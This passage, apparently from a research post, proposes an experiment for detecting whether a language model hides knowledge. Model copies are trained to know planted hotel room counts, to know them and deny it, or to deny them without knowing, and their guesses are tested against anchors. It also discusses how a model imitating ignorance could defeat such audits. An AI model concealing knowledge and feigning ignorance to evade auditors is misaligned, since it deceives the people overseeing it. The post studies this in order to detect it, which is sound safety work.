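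Holtzman and West gave the reader a candidate word to match with a story, whereas the classifiers had to detect that a model was hiding something without knowing the topic. An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding a particular number is more like the reader. But if the model can imitate how it behaves when it does not know a number, comparing its guesses with those for invented hotels will not show whether it knows this one.

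### A test with planted numbers

Researchers could first try the forced-guess test on numbers that they had planted themselves. The existing secret-keeping models would not do, because their secrets are a word, an instruction and the user's gender. A new experiment could use three copies of one model and many invented hotels, each with a randomly chosen number of rooms:

1. Train one copy to know the numbers and state them when asked.
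2. Train another to know them and use them in related tasks, but deny knowing them.
3. Train the last to deny knowing them without ever teaching it the numbers.

If the test works, the first two copies should resist the anchors and the third should follow them. The second copy's guesses should also be close to the planted numbers. Because those numbers are random, a default guess or knowledge of the usual range could match them only by chance.

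The third copy needs as much training as the second, because training itself can leave traces. Ashok and colleagues found that models trained to conceal a topic wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, which may be why classifiers detected them so easily. Cywiński and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into their training data because the secrets in an earlier version were unrealistically easy to read from the activations. A planted number could likewise be easier to find than one a model had learned in the ordinary way, so success in this experiment would not guarantee success elsewhere.
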